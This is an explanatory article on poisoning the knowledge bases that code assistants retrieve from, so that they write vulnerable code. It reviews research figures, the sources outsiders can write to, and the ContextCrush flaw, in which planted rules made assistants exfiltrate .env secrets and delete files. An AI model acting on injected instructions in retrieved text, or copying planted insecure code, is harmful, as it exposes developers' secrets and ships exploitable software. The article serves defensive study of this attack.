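# Poisoning the sources that code assistants retrieve from, so that they write vulnerable code

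## How do code assistants use retrieved material, and what does poisoning it mean?

Code assistants use a large language model to write and edit software at a developer's request. Well-known examples include GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor. The model's training data usually doesn't include the developer's own project, and it may be out of date for libraries that change quickly. Many assistants therefore search for related code or documentation and add it to the model's prompt before writing code. This is called retrieval-augmented code generation (RACG), and the indexed collection being searched is the knowledge base.

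Anyone who can add to the knowledge base can influence the code the assistant writes, without access to the model. A poisoned entry is one that an attacker adds for that purpose. The attacker may want the code to contain a security hole to exploit later, or to import a package the attacker controls.

Code assistants have good reasons to retrieve material. When GitHub released instant code search indexing for Copilot, it listed reuse of a repository's existing functions and suggestions in the project's own style among the benefits (GitHub, 2025). Copilot's agents can also search other GitHub repositories, for instance to look up an API in an upstream library (Visual Studio Code, *How Copilot understands your workspace*). Retrieval also reduces errors in which a model working from memory writes a plausible call to a function that does not exist. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko,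 2026) describes it as a widespread remedy for them. These benefits depend on the model using what the search returns, and that same reliance makes poisoning possible.

### One request, from search to code

Suppose a developer working in C types "ask the user for their name and store it". The retriever, the component that ranks entries by relevance, has to find useful code among perhaps ten thousand functions. It can do this in two ways.

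Sparse retrieval looks for entries that share words with the request. The standard method, BM25, scores an entry by how often the request's words occur in it and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval compares meaning instead, using an embedding model that turns the request and each entry into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The retriever then picks the entries whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the request's, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

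Suppose the knowledge base holds two functions, `read_line`, commented "get one line of keyboard input", and `rename_user`, commented "change the name of a user account". The developer needs `read_line`, but BM25 ranks `rename_user` higher because it shares the words "name" and "user" with the request, while `read_line` shares none. A dense retriever might rank `read_line` first, with a cosine of 0.8 against 0.4 for `rename_user` (invented figures). Cursor gives a similar example from its own product, in which a question about where a project handles authentication could return a session file that never contains the word "authentication". Word matching works better when the developer already knows the exact name of a class or an error.

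Dense retrieval can be much more accurate than word matching. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched about 12,000 functions using plain-language descriptions of what each one does. A dense retriever ranked the right function first for 79% of the descriptions, and BM25, a word-matching method, did so for 14%. Matching English descriptions against code is close to the worst case for word matching, so these figures don't establish a general ranking. Dense retrieval also produces near misses. In an example from GitHub, an older Copilot embedding model returned a method called `find` when the developer had asked for the one that finds a single item, `findOne`.

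Both methods score material by how closely it resembles the request, not by how safe it is, so an insecure function that does the requested job scores about as high as a secure one.

Many systems then add a re-ranker, a second model that reads the request and one candidate together and rescores the pair. This takes more computation than comparing vectors prepared in advance, so the re-ranker sees only the retriever's short list. Gadey and colleagues write the whole process in three lines, with q for the request and C for the knowledge base:

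R = Retrieve(q, C, K)

E = Rerank(q, R, k)

y = LLM(q, E)

K might be 20 and k might be 3. The assistant pastes the three surviving entries into a prompt along with the request, and the model writes the code, y. The last line matters for security because the output depends on E, and therefore on whoever wrote the entries in E.

### What a planted flaw looks like

Lin and colleagues illustrate the danger with `gets`, an old C function that reads a line of input into memory. If the retrieved example reads the user's name with `gets`, the generated function may well do the same. `gets` doesn't check how much room the program has set aside for the input. If there is room for 64 characters and someone types 500, the rest overwrites neighbouring memory, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. The safer `fgets` takes the size of the space as an argument and stops reading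 when the space is full.

Security researchers classify such flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaw types. For example, writing input into a buffer without checking its size is CWE-120, and SQL injection, in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command, is CWE-89. A specific flaw found in a particular product gets a different label, a CVE number. Poisoning experiments mostly count by CWE because they test whether a type of flaw appears in a newly written program.

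A taint chain is the path untrusted input takes through a program from where it enters (the source) to a dangerous operation (the sink), with no effective check in between. With `gets`, a single call reads the keyboard input and writes it to the fixed-size buffer. In SQL injection the chain is usually longer. The program takes text from a web form, trims it and joins it to the rest of a query, and the database executes the result. The text is still unsafe after trimming and joining. A proper check anywhere on the path would break the chain, so an attacker who starts from sound code may need to change only that check.

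(`gets` itself would make poor poison today. The C standard dropped it in 2011 and common compilers and linkers warn about it. It serves here because the flaw fits in one call.)

### Two conditions, and their product

Researchers used this attack on question-answering systems before applying it to code assistants. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) planted false texts in the systems' knowledge bases so that, for example, a question about who runs OpenAI would get the answer "Tim Cook". The attacker could not read the knowledge base or the model. On Natural Questions, a standard dataset, the attacker planted five texts per question among about 2.7 million genuine ones, and the systems gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions.

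Zou and colleagues used this set-up to derive two conditions that every attack of this kind must meet. The search must return the poisoned entry (the retrieval condition), and the model must follow it once it is in the prompt (the generation condition). Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. For example, a text that merely repeats the question is easy to find but contains no answer to copy. They therefore built each text from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to state the false claim.

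The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(the search returns the entry) × P(the model follows it, once returned)

Suppose the search returns the poisoned entry for 120 of 200 requests for the targeted function, or 60%, and the model copies the flaw in half of those cases, producing 60 vulnerable programs. The attack's success rate is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%. A defender who halves either rate halves the attack's success rate, and reducing either to zero stops the attack regardless of the other.

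The two factors can differ widely. Gadey and colleagues gave a poisoned system 50 programming tasks for which they had prepared no poison. The search still returned poisoned entries for 8 of them, and 6 of those 8 outputs contained a flaw of the intended kind, so the overall rate was 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.12. Eight cases are too few to estimate the second factor precisely, but the low overall rate here was clearly due mainly to retrieval.

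Both probabilities depend on the competing entries as well as the poisoned one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the attack in *PoisonedRAG* works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones in the search results. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by adding more correct texts to the knowledge base. In their own set-up, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions items fell from 62% to 11% after a medium-sized addition and 3% after a large one. Their score for how well the search returned the planted texts also fell, from 0.96 to 0.48 to 0.19, so the correct texts were keeping planted texts out of the prompt as well as weakening the effect of those that got in. Whether code gets the same protection presumably depends on how many sound functions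 match a given request, and for an unusual task there may be only one or two.

The search itself also varies more than the three-line version suggests. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), a survey of the field, treats retrieval as an evolving process instead of a fixed pipeline, and current products bear this out. Asked to add error handling to a payment service, a Copilot agent might search by meaning for payment code, look for existing error-handling patterns with grep (a tool that finds exact text), trace where other code calls the payment functions, and then read the files it found. Claude Code works through grep and file reading with no prebuilt index, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases*. Cursor once reported that semantic search made its agent 12.5% more accurate on average at answering questions about a codebase. It has since stopped building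 such an index, going by what appears to be a staff reply in a forum thread, *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*

Both conditions still apply, but an entry meets the first one differently. According to Visual Studio Code, when Copilot's agent runs a text search, every match is added to the conversation, even if the agent never opens the file, so a line from a poisoned file can reach the model through the search results alone.

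### Why code is a different target

A false answer about a company's chief executive only has to be believed, but vulnerable code also has to run. Lin and colleagues point out that a developer will throw away a program that fails, along with its vulnerability. The poisoned entry must therefore lead to code that does the requested job and is unsafe only for inputs the developer is unlikely to try. The `gets` version of the name function, for example, works for every name anyone would normally type.

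This probably adds only a light burden for the attacker. A planted false fact has to compete with texts that contradict it, whereas an insecure function doesn't conflict with a request that never mentioned security. The function also already appears relevant in the search because it does the requested job. However, code can be checked mechanically, for example with a static analyser, a tool that looks for flaws in source code without running it. There is no real counterpart for checking statements of fact, so the attacker faces a difficulty here that someone planting false facts does not.

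### What this attack is not

Poisoning training data is an older threat, in which the attacker plants material that shapes the model's weights. The attacker must plant it before training, and it then affects every product that uses the model. A poisoned entry in a knowledge base, by contrast, works only when a search returns it, and it stops working once someone deletes it, though programs already written keep their flaws. The training data and the knowledge base can be separate. For example, GitHub states that Copilot does not use an indexed repository for model training.

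Prompt injection is more closely related. The attacker hides an instruction in text that the model will read and relies on the model to follow it. A poisoned entry is instead an example, which the model imitates as it would any other. Zou and colleagues held that injection was easier to detect and also less effective against retrieval systems, since the injected text isn't designed to be retrieved. The detection point is plausible, but the claim about effectiveness has not held up well. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, prompt injection succeeded on 94% of the original Natural Questions items, against 62% for *PoisonedRAG*. The two attacks can also overlap, because an attacker can put an instruction in a code comment inside a knowledge base, where the search has to retrieve it like any other entry.

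Models often write insecure code even when nobody has planted any. With no poison in the knowledge base, Lin and colleagues still found 18% to 29% of generated programs vulnerable, depending on the model and the retriever. These figures are rough, because they used a language model to judge the programs, and it was right in 72% to 84% of the cases they checked by hand. Gadey and colleagues gave one model sound examples for 85 requests, and 25 of the outputs contained the flaw they were looking for. A knowledge base can also pick up flawed functions by accident, because honest developers publish them. Lin and colleagues used such functions, taken from real projects, as their poisoned entries, and the text of a flawed function doesn't show whether someone placed it there on purpose.

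Two measures should therefore be kept separate. The vulnerability rate is the share of generated programs with a security flaw, whatever the cause. The attack success rate is the share of targeted requests for which the attacker's goal is met, and each study defines that goal differently. Even the attack success rate can overstate the poison's effect. In the made-up example, 60 of the 120 programs written with the poisoned entry in the prompt had the flaw. If the model would have produced the same flaw in 20% of those 120 programs anyway, 24 of the 60 would have been flawed without the attack. The poison would then have added 36 flawed programs out of 200, or 18%, while the attack success rate would be 30%.

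## Which of an assistant's sources can an outsider write to?

To poison what an assistant retrieves, an attacker has to write to a source the assistant searches. Many sources require only a free account. Adding a new item is usually much easier than changing an existing one. For example, anyone can publish a repository on GitHub, but changing the code of a popular library means persuading its maintainers to accept the change or breaking into one of their accounts. Most outsiders can therefore only add new items, and they depend on the search step ranking their entry above the genuine ones.

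The table lists the main sources, roughly from the easiest for a stranger to write to down to the hardest.

| Source | Who can write to it | What review stands in the way | How the text reaches the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages found by live search | Anyone with a website | None before publication; afterwards, only the search engine's ranking | The assistant runs a web search and adds extracts or whole pages |
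| Question-and-answer posts | Anyone who registers | Votes and moderators, mostly after posting | Live search, or an index built from a copy of the site |
| Public repositories | Anyone, in a repository of their own | None for a new repository; maintainers review changes to an existing one | An agent searches GitHub, or a team indexes code it has downloaded |
| Published datasets | Anyone with an account on the hosting site | Automatic malware scans on some sites | A team downloads the dataset and builds its knowledge base from it |
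| Package documentation | Anyone, for a new package; only maintainers, for an existing one | Automatic checks at some registries, rarely a human reader | Live search, or a documentation service |
| Shared documentation services | Anyone, in the case of Context7 | Automatic filters, and reports from users | The assistant asks the service about a library |
| Files inside a project's dependencies | The package's maintainers, or whoever takes over their account | The project's own decision to install or update the package | The assistant searches or opens the installed files |
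| Internal wikis | Employees and contractors | Often none; edits appear at once | A connector to the wiki, or an index of its pages |
| Private repositories | People with commit rights | Code review, where the team practises it | The assistant gathers files from the open project |

On Stack Overflow, the best-known question-and-answer site for programmers, a new answer appears immediately. An edit to someone else's answer has to wait for other users' approval unless the editor has at least 2,000 reputation points. Votes come later and probably offer little protection against this attack, because people tend to vote for answers that solve their problem, and an insecure answer can still solve it.

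A team that builds its knowledge base from a downloaded dataset keeps everything in that copy, even if the hosting site later deletes the original. To remove the deleted material, someone on the team has to notice the deletion and rebuild the index.

Packages appear twice in the table because an assistant can read their text before or after they are installed. It may read a package's README on the web while choosing a library, and anyone can publish a package with a README. Files inside an installed package are harder for an attacker to reach, because someone has to add the attacker's package to the project or the attacker has to take over a package the project already uses. Even then, the assistant may not see the files, because text-search tools such as ripgrep skip files that a project tells Git to ignore by default, and these usually include installed packages. The assistant may have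 to open such a file deliberately, for example to check what arguments a function takes.

The risk to private repositories comes mostly from insiders and stolen accounts. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who already has commit rights and makes harmless-looking changes to shared code. Once the team merges a change, version control copies it to every teammate's machine, where their assistants can read it.

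Outside text also gets into closed sources without a break-in, for example when a developer copies a Stack Overflow answer into the company wiki or pastes a function from a public repository into a private one. The copy looks like the company's own material, often with no record of where it came from. So outsiders have written more of an internal knowledge base than its edit permissions suggest.

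The danger of a source also depends on how often the search returns the attacker's entry, so the table doesn't rank the sources by danger. Suppose an attacker's web page competes with thousands of others on the same subject and turns up for 1 request in 1,000. A page on the company wiki about an in-house payment library may have no competitors and turn up for 9 requests in 10 (both figures are invented). The wiki is much harder to write to, but the search returns an entry there for a far larger share of requests. But the wiki page can reach developers at only one company, while the web page can reach developers at any company.

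### What seven assistants sent to their models

Assistants collect much of this material without being asked. Štorek and colleagues surveyed seven of them: GitHub Copilot, Cody, Codeium, Continue, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine. They routed the assistants' network traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the assistant and its model, to see what the assistants sent.

All seven assistants automatically drew on code from the file the developer was working on. All except Continue also drew on other files in the project, and Copilot and Cody drew on other projects as well. This helps an outsider if one of those other projects accepts contributions from strangers.

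The assistants joined the gathered snippets into one long string without showing the model or the developer who wrote each part. A function by a contributor who had joined the week before was therefore presented the same way as one by a senior colleague.

Štorek and colleagues report that none of the seven assistants let developers view, limit or log the context it gathered. Developers could add material by hand, for instance by pointing Cursor or Continue at a folder or the entire codebase, but these features did not let them remove anything the assistant had picked itself. Chat interfaces also carried context over from earlier sessions, so users could lose track of what was still included.

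The survey is old for this field. Codeium, for example, renamed itself Windsurf in 2025. Assistants still gather material automatically, as the Copilot agent does when it runs its own searches. The finding about control is less accurate now, because agents that work step by step usually list the searches they run and the files they open. Cursor also lets a project name files for the assistant to ignore, and GitHub offers organisations a similar setting for Copilot.

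These controls work by file path, so they are better suited to keeping passwords out of prompts than to keeping out poisoned content. A developer who sees `utils.py` in the list of opened files still doesn't know who last changed the line that the model copied.

### Context7, a documentation service open to submissions

A shared documentation service takes in text from many strangers and delivers it to many assistants, so a single poisoned entry could spread widely. The best-documented case is Context7, run by Upstash. It supplies up-to-date library documentation to assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data.

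By the time of the 2026 disclosure, Context7's server program had around 50,000 stars on GitHub and more than 8 million downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Pik (2025) noted in *External Data Sources + MCP Servers = Potential New Risks* that Microsoft also featured Context7 in a curated list for Visual Studio Code and used it in an experimental feature for setting up new projects.

To add an entry to Context7, someone only has to submit a public repository or a website. Context7 parses the documentation, indexes it and makes it available under an identifier of the form `/org/project`. When a developer later asks for code that uses the library, the assistant requests the relevant documentation, and the returned extracts go into the prompt. Context7's README, in a copy on Hugging Face, recommends a standing rule that makes the assistant call Context7 without the developer having to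 ask each time.

Anyone can submit a source to Context7, as Shannon, an engineer on the product, acknowledges in *Quality and Safety in Context7*. In August 2025 Pik reported that Upstash was about to require people to sign up before adding a source, which suggests that submitters didn't need an account until then.

Changing the entry for somebody else's library is harder. According to Context7, the library's authors can claim the entry, and other people can propose changes to its configuration through a pull request. The maintainers can refuse the request. So Context7 follows the general pattern, in which a stranger can easily add a library but needs permission to alter a well-known one.

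The new library then has to be chosen over its rivals. Shannon describes two scores that affect this choice. A trust score draws on signals such as the submitter's number of repositories, total stars, followers and account age. For websites, the signals include the number of links from other sites. A benchmark score measures how well the documentation answers questions a developer might ask, and Context7 favours the higher-scoring library when several are similar.

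Neither score measures whether the code examples are secure. A thorough, well-organised set of insecure examples could do well on the benchmark, because it would answer the questions. Owners who claim a library can also update its benchmark questions, which may give an attacker some influence over the library's score. No published test shows whether this works in practice, but Noma Labs, the research team that later found the ContextCrush flaw, warned that attackers could manipulate reputation signals and trust scores.

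Context7 also puts a "verified" checkmark next to some libraries. A library can get one if it has a trust score of at least 9, if it is heavily used and has a trust score of at least 6, or if its owner has claimed it. Context7's *Claim Your Library* describes claiming as a check of ownership, and an attacker does own a library they created. When Shannon wrote, the checkmark was only a visual sign on the website, but the team planned to use it in ranking too.

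### ContextCrush

Context7's Custom Rules feature let library owners write instructions to help assistants interpret the documentation that owners supplied. Noma Labs found that Context7 passed these instructions to assistants without filtering or changing them. The researchers named the flaw ContextCrush.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attack needed no contact with the victim's computer. The attacker registered a new library with a GitHub account, wrote malicious instructions in its Custom Rules, and waited for a developer's assistant to look the library up. The instructions then arrived alongside ordinary documentation, through a server that the developer had chosen to connect. The assistant could not reliably tell the instructions from the documentation, and it could act with whatever permissions it had on the developer's machine.

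In Noma's demonstration, the planted rules made an assistant search for `.env` files, which often hold passwords and access keys. The assistant sent their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, then deleted local files on the pretext of cleaning up.

Noma's demonstration used prompt injection for theft and destruction. It proves that a stranger could write to Context7 and that an assistant would act on the text it retrieved. Because Noma planted instructions and not insecure example code, the demonstration doesn't show whether Context7 would lead an assistant to write vulnerable code, or how often a model would copy an insecure example from it.

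Noma disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work on it the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that cleaned up the rules and added other safeguards. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack.

The flaw received a public identifier on 18 August, nearly six months after the fix, when the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026). The entry covers Context7 up to version 2.1.2 and calls the feature "Custom AI Instructions". VulnCheck, the security company that supplied the entry, credits Noma researcher Eli Ainhorn in its own advisory, *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*.

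Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical, but VulnCheck scored it 6.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 6.4 is medium and critical starts at 9. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had not made its own assessment when it published the entry.

Much of the gap probably comes from where the harm occurs. VulnCheck rated the flaw as causing no damage to Context7 and high damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of other systems, meaning the developer's machine. The current version of CVSS gives harm to other systems less weight than the same harm to the vulnerable product. The score also doesn't count how many people use the product, which is a large part of why this flaw attracted attention. Any service that only passes on poisoned content will tend to get a moderate score, even when the damage elsewhere is serious.

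### What the fix left open

The February fix dealt with the owners' rules, but the documentation itself still comes from the public. Context7's *Prompt Injection and Malware Pattern Detection* describes a classifier that Upstash uses to check each piece and keep out anything flagged. Shannon describes the injection check as a two-pass system that tries to avoid rejecting harmless submissions. In an undated post on the service's quality, Upstash said it blocked snippets flagged "with high confidence", so doubtful ones could presumably get through.

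These filters look for prompt injection and malware, and an insecure code example is usually neither. For example, a documentation page might show code that builds a database query by joining strings. The page contains no instruction to the assistant, and the code does no harm until someone copies it into a program and an attacker sends that program the right input. Akar writes in *Context7 is Ready for Enterprise* that the classifier also discards "malicious snippets", which might catch a blatant backdoor. But Upstash has not published figures for how it handles ordinary-looking code with a missing check.

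Users can report a library, which provides a second defence. Upstash stated that it reviewed reports almost daily and had updated or disabled hundreds of repositories in response. Reporting works best for missing or obviously fraudulent content, because users have little reason to complain about an insecure example that does what they wanted. In its terms, Upstash disclaims responsibility for the accuracy and security of community contributions, so customers have to check them. Akar explains that teams can restrict which sources they accept, for instance to repositories with more than 1,000 stars. GitHub hosts an instruction file for using Context7 with Copilot, under which Copilot should treat retrieved documentation as fallible and prefer the vendor's official documentation for security-sensitive code.

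Six months before ContextCrush, Pik reported that researchers at the security company Backslash had found ways to poison AI-written code through Context7. This is closer to the present subject than Noma's demonstration, but Pik gave no method or results, and Backslash sells a product for the problem. He argued that this was not strictly a vulnerability in Context7, since any service that connects outside text to an assistant has the same weakness and can't control what the assistant does with the text. That seems right for insecure examples in the documentation itself. ContextCrush is partly an exception, because passing on owners' instructions unfiltered was a specific mistake that Upstash could fix.

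Nobody is known to have used ContextCrush against real developers, but criminals have already hidden text intended for coding assistants in the TrapDoor packages of May 2026. Whoever planted it evidently expected an assistant to read what was in the package.

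## How few poisoned examples are enough?

One poisoned entry can be enough for one request if the attacker can predict what the developer will ask for. Otherwise, the attacker needs thousands. Both results come from Lin and colleagues. Their most quoted figure, that a single poisoned example can make 48% of the generated code vulnerable, is easy to misread because its meaning depends on how they ran the test.

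### The set-up

Lin and colleagues needed safe and unsafe versions of the same code, so they used ReposVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. After they removed very short functions and test code, 12,053 functions remained: 6,956 in C, 2,810 in Java, 1,777 in Python and 510 in C++. The flaws covered 236 CWE types. Each function had a vulnerable version, a fixed version and a plain-language description, which served as the developer's request. A language model wrote the description from the fixed version when a function had no suitable comment. The researchers checked a sample of these generated descriptions and found 86% accurate.

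The knowledge base held all the fixed versions, and the attacker took the poisoned examples from the vulnerable ones. The system searched with either BM25 or JINA, a dense retriever, and in most of the tests it put only the top result into the prompt. The models that wrote the code were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and two specialised for code, CodeLlama-13B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B. The attacker had no access to the system's retriever and used a different embedding model to choose the poisoned examples.

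Another language model then judged whether each program was vulnerable by checking for the flaw that the requested function had originally contained. If the prompt had included a vulnerable example, the judge also checked for the flaw in that example. It therefore had more chances to find a flaw when the search had returned poison, which may exaggerate the effect somewhat. This doesn't happen when the poison is the vulnerable version of the requested function itself, because both flaws are then the same.

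The test had two kinds of attacker. In Scenario I, the attacker can predict requests, for instance by reading a project's public requirements or following its code reviews, and plants the one to nine vulnerable functions that best match each request. In Scenario II, the attacker can't see the requests, so they target common functions. A clustering algorithm (k-means) groups similar functions in the knowledge base. The attacker picks the functions nearest the centre of each group and, for each one, plants the most similar vulnerable function they have.

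The table shows vulnerability rates in percent when the prompt contains one example. The last two columns give the number of functions the attacker picked in Scenario II, as a share of the original knowledge base.

| Retriever and model | No poison | Scenario I, 1 entry per request | Scenario I, 9 entries per request | Scenario II, 20% | Scenario II, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JINA, GPT-4o | 26 | 42 | 47 | 32 | 47 |
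| JINA, Llama-3 | 18 | 34 | 37 | 28 | 38 |
| JINA, CodeLlama | 29 | 48 | 53 | 36 | 52 |
| JINA, DeepSeek-Coder | 25 | 44 | 50 | 32 | 50 |
| *JINA, prompts with poison* | *0* | *38* | *42* | *9* | *42* |
| BM25, GPT-4o | 27 | 30 | 33 | 29 | 37 |
| BM25, Llama-3 | 22 | 28 | 33 | 26 | 40 |
| BM25, CodeLlama | 27 | 33 | 37 | 35 | 45 |
| BM25, DeepSeek-Coder | 28 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 43 |
| *BM25, prompts with poison* | *0* | *5* | *7* | *6* | *43* |

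### When the attacker can predict the request

With JINA, a single poisoned entry raised CodeLlama's vulnerability rate from 29% to 48% and GPT-4o's from 26% to 42%. Eight more entries added only about five percentage points to each rate. The extra entries had little effect because they rarely got into the prompt. The share of prompts containing poison rose only from 38% to 42%. The prompt had room for one example, and if a sound entry ranked above the best-matching poisoned one, it usually ranked above the weaker matches too.

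The 38% figure probably arose because the knowledge base also contained the fixed version of each poisoned function. A fix often changes only a line or two, which is too little for a retriever to distinguish the versions. JINA ranked the right function first for 79% of the descriptions, so choosing between the two versions at random would return the vulnerable one about 40% of the time. BM25 ranked the right function first for 14%, so a random choice would return the vulnerable version about 7% of the time. Both estimates are close to the observed rates, though this explanation is an inference from the set-up.

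A real attacker could do better or worse than this. Many knowledge bases won't contain a secure version of the function the developer wants, so the poisoned example wouldn't have to compete with one. But the attacker will rarely have a vulnerable copy of exactly that function.

The models also copied heavily, in part because the knowledge base contained the right answer. Lin and colleagues scored how closely the generated code resembled the fixed version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any poisoning, GPT-4o scored 0.75 with JINA and 0.18 with BM25. With nine poisoned entries, it scored 0.74 with JINA. They take the stable score as a sign that the poisoned code still works, though a resemblance score can't show that a program runs.

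### What the 48% means

Lin and colleagues chose a separate set of poisoned entries for each request, so the 48% does not mean that one bad file in a knowledge base affects half of everything the assistant writes. One entry among 12,054 is a poisoning ratio of 0.008%, but that ratio covers only one targeted request. An attacker who wanted to target 500 different requests in the same way would need roughly 500 entries, or 4% of the knowledge base. Targeting all 12,053 requests would take about as many poisoned entries as genuine ones.

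Poisoning ratios in this field generally need to be read as the number of poisoned entries per request. The 0.7% in *CodePoisonRAG*, for example, is 85 entries for 85 anticipated tasks. The ratio also depends on the size of the knowledge base, which may have little to do with how hard the attack is. One well-matched entry is 1% of a collection of 100 functions and 0.0001% of a collection of a million, but in either case it mostly has to outrank the few entries that resemble the same request.

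The 48% also includes programs that would have been vulnerable anyway. CodeLlama's rate was 29% without the poison, so the poison added 19 vulnerable programs per 100. It also added 19 for DeepSeek-Coder, and 16 each for GPT-4o and Llama-3. Gadey and colleagues cite 0.48 as the earlier method's average attack success rate, but that figure appears to be this vulnerability rate, which covers only one model and counts flaws from every cause.

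Looked at another way, the 48% understates the danger of a poisoned example that does reach the prompt, because 62% of the requests never retrieved one. Suppose those requests kept the 29% baseline, and let v be the vulnerability rate among the 38% that did retrieve poison. Then:

0.48 = 0.62 × 0.29 + 0.38 × v

v = (0.48 − 0.18) / 0.38 ≈ 0.79

So about four in five programs written with a poisoned example in the prompt would be vulnerable. The same calculation gives 75% for DeepSeek-Coder, 68% for GPT-4o and 60% for Llama-3.

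The assumption about the other 62% is doubtful, though. With BM25, one poisoned entry per request raised CodeLlama's rate of vulnerable programs from 27% to 33%, although only 5% of prompts contained poison. Even if every one of those prompts had led to a vulnerable program, the rate would have reached only about 31%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, so something else must have raised the rate slightly, perhaps noise in the judging.

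The JINA estimate itself may be too high. Requests for which the search finds no good match probably produce more flawed code than average, and all of them are in the 62%. If their rate of flawed code is above 29%, v must be below 0.79.

A more direct measurement supports this. Lin and colleagues broke down the results by flaw type for requests that had retrieved vulnerable code, with five poisoned entries per request and both retrievers combined. CodeLlama's rate was above 79% for only two of the 25 types they listed, and the simple average across the 25 was about 59%. For CodeLlama, 60% to 80% seems a reasonable estimate. Even 60% is far above 29%, so the models clearly picked up flaws from the examples.

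### When the attacker has to guess

In Scenario II, an attacker who picked 20% of the functions planted about 2,400 entries, or about 17% of the resulting knowledge base. CodeLlama's rate of vulnerable code with JINA then rose from 29% to 36%, a 7-point increase, compared with 19 points when the attacker planted one well-aimed entry per request. The poisoned entries got into only 9% of the prompts, and getting them into 35% took more than 9,600 entries.

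Few attackers could add that much to a maintained collection. But the test also put this attacker at a disadvantage, because it requested every function exactly once, so there was nothing to gain from targeting common ones. The 9% result is about what random choice would give, since one function in five has a poisoned alternative, which would be chosen about half the time.

Real developers often ask for the same things, such as login forms, file uploads and database queries. An attacker who guessed a few of these would reach many requests with each entry. The test by Gadey and colleagues on unanticipated tasks suggests this, since their 85 entries reached 16% of those requests, compared with 9% for the 2,400 entries here. The comparison is loose because their prompts held three examples instead of one and they picked the tasks to cover the same types of flaw.

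So Scenario II probably understates what a sensible attacker could do without seeing the requests. Scenario I overstates it, because it gives the attacker the exact wording of each request. A real attacker would usually know something in between, such as that many people will soon want code for a newly released library.

### What makes the poison stronger

The JINA retriever put far more of the aimed poison into prompts than BM25 did (38% against 5%), and vulnerability rates were higher as a result. BM25 is still not a defence, because it missed the poison by missing most of the relevant code. A developer using it would lose the benefit of retrieval along with the risk. When the attacker planted a match for every function in the knowledge base, 43% of BM25's prompts contained poison, about the same as JINA's 42%.

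Lin and colleagues suggest that a system could use the second-best match instead of the best, or choose at random from several good ones, but they left this for future work. It might not help much in their set-up, since the second-best match would often be the other version of the same function. The change would then mostly affect which requests received poisoned code.

**Similarity between the example and the request.** In Scenario I, 28% of programs were vulnerable when the retrieved example barely resembled the request (a cosine similarity below 0.2), and 53% were vulnerable when the two were very close (0.8 or above). This difference can't be attributed to similarity alone, because the attacker chose poison to match the request. As a result, 42% of the closest examples were poisoned, compared with 8% of the least similar ones.

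The two retrievers are easier to compare on the fully poisoned knowledge base, where they delivered almost equal amounts of poison but JINA's examples were more relevant. GPT-4o's vulnerability rate rose by 21 points with JINA and 10 with BM25. DeepSeek-Coder's rose by 25 and 15, and CodeLlama's by 23 and 18. For Llama-3, the difference between retrievers was only two points. A more relevant poisoned example therefore seems more likely both to get into the prompt and to be copied by the model.

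Many systems give the model several examples. With JINA and five poisoned entries per request, going from one example to three raised the average vulnerability rate from 46% to 49%. Lin and colleagues report this as a 6.5% increase, relative to the 46%. Llama-3's rate rose most, from 37% to 42%. In Scenario II, GPT-4o's rate fell slightly, from 38% to 36%.

The small size of the change is more surprising than its direction. With three examples, the average prompt contained about 1.3 poisoned ones, up from 0.4, but this added only three points. This is probably because a prompt with three examples often has room for both versions of the function, so the model also sees the sound one.

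Lin and colleagues conclude that models specialised for code are more at risk than general ones. CodeLlama had the highest rates with JINA, but it also had the highest rates before poisoning. The poison added 19 points to each code model and 16 to each general one, and such a small difference among four models is weak evidence for their conclusion.

They also conclude that C++ is the most exposed programming language and that models are more resistant in Java. The evidence for this is weak. In the most effective attack, Scenario I with JINA, the average rates were 45% for C, 47% for C++, 46% for Java and 45% for Python. C++ stood out more with BM25, at 42% against 30% for C, but the dataset has only 510 C++ functions. The pattern also varied by model. CodeLlama's rate was higher in C (54%) than in Python (39%), while Llama-3's was lower in C (30%) than in Python (48%). Without a clean baseline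 for each language, it's hard to say how much of any difference the poison caused.

**The type of flaw.** Among requests that retrieved vulnerable code, the rate varied widely with the type of flaw in the example. Of the ten types at the top of MITRE's list of dangerous weaknesses (MITRE is the organisation that maintains the CWE), these four show the range, averaged over the four models:

| Flaw in the retrieved example | Scenario I | Scenario II |
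|---|---|---|
| CWE-352, cross-site request forgery | 79% | 78% |
| CWE-862, missing authorisation | 71% | 56% |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | 62% | 48% |
| CWE-434, unrestricted upload of dangerous files | 36% | 26% |

In cross-site request forgery, a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, such as a money transfer. The usual protection is a secret token that the program checks with each request. Lin and colleagues suggest checking knowledge bases especially carefully for this flaw, because examples containing it led to vulnerable code most often.

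That advice may be premature, since these figures have no clean baseline either. A model that writes a single function may well leave out the token check whatever example it sees. The figures offer some support for this, because the rate for CWE-352 was the same whether or not the attacker knew the request, while the rate for SQL injection was 14 points lower when the attacker didn't know it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the rate for CWE-434 is low because the check it needs is simple, which makes the vulnerability easier for models to avoid.

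### Poison in one language, code in another

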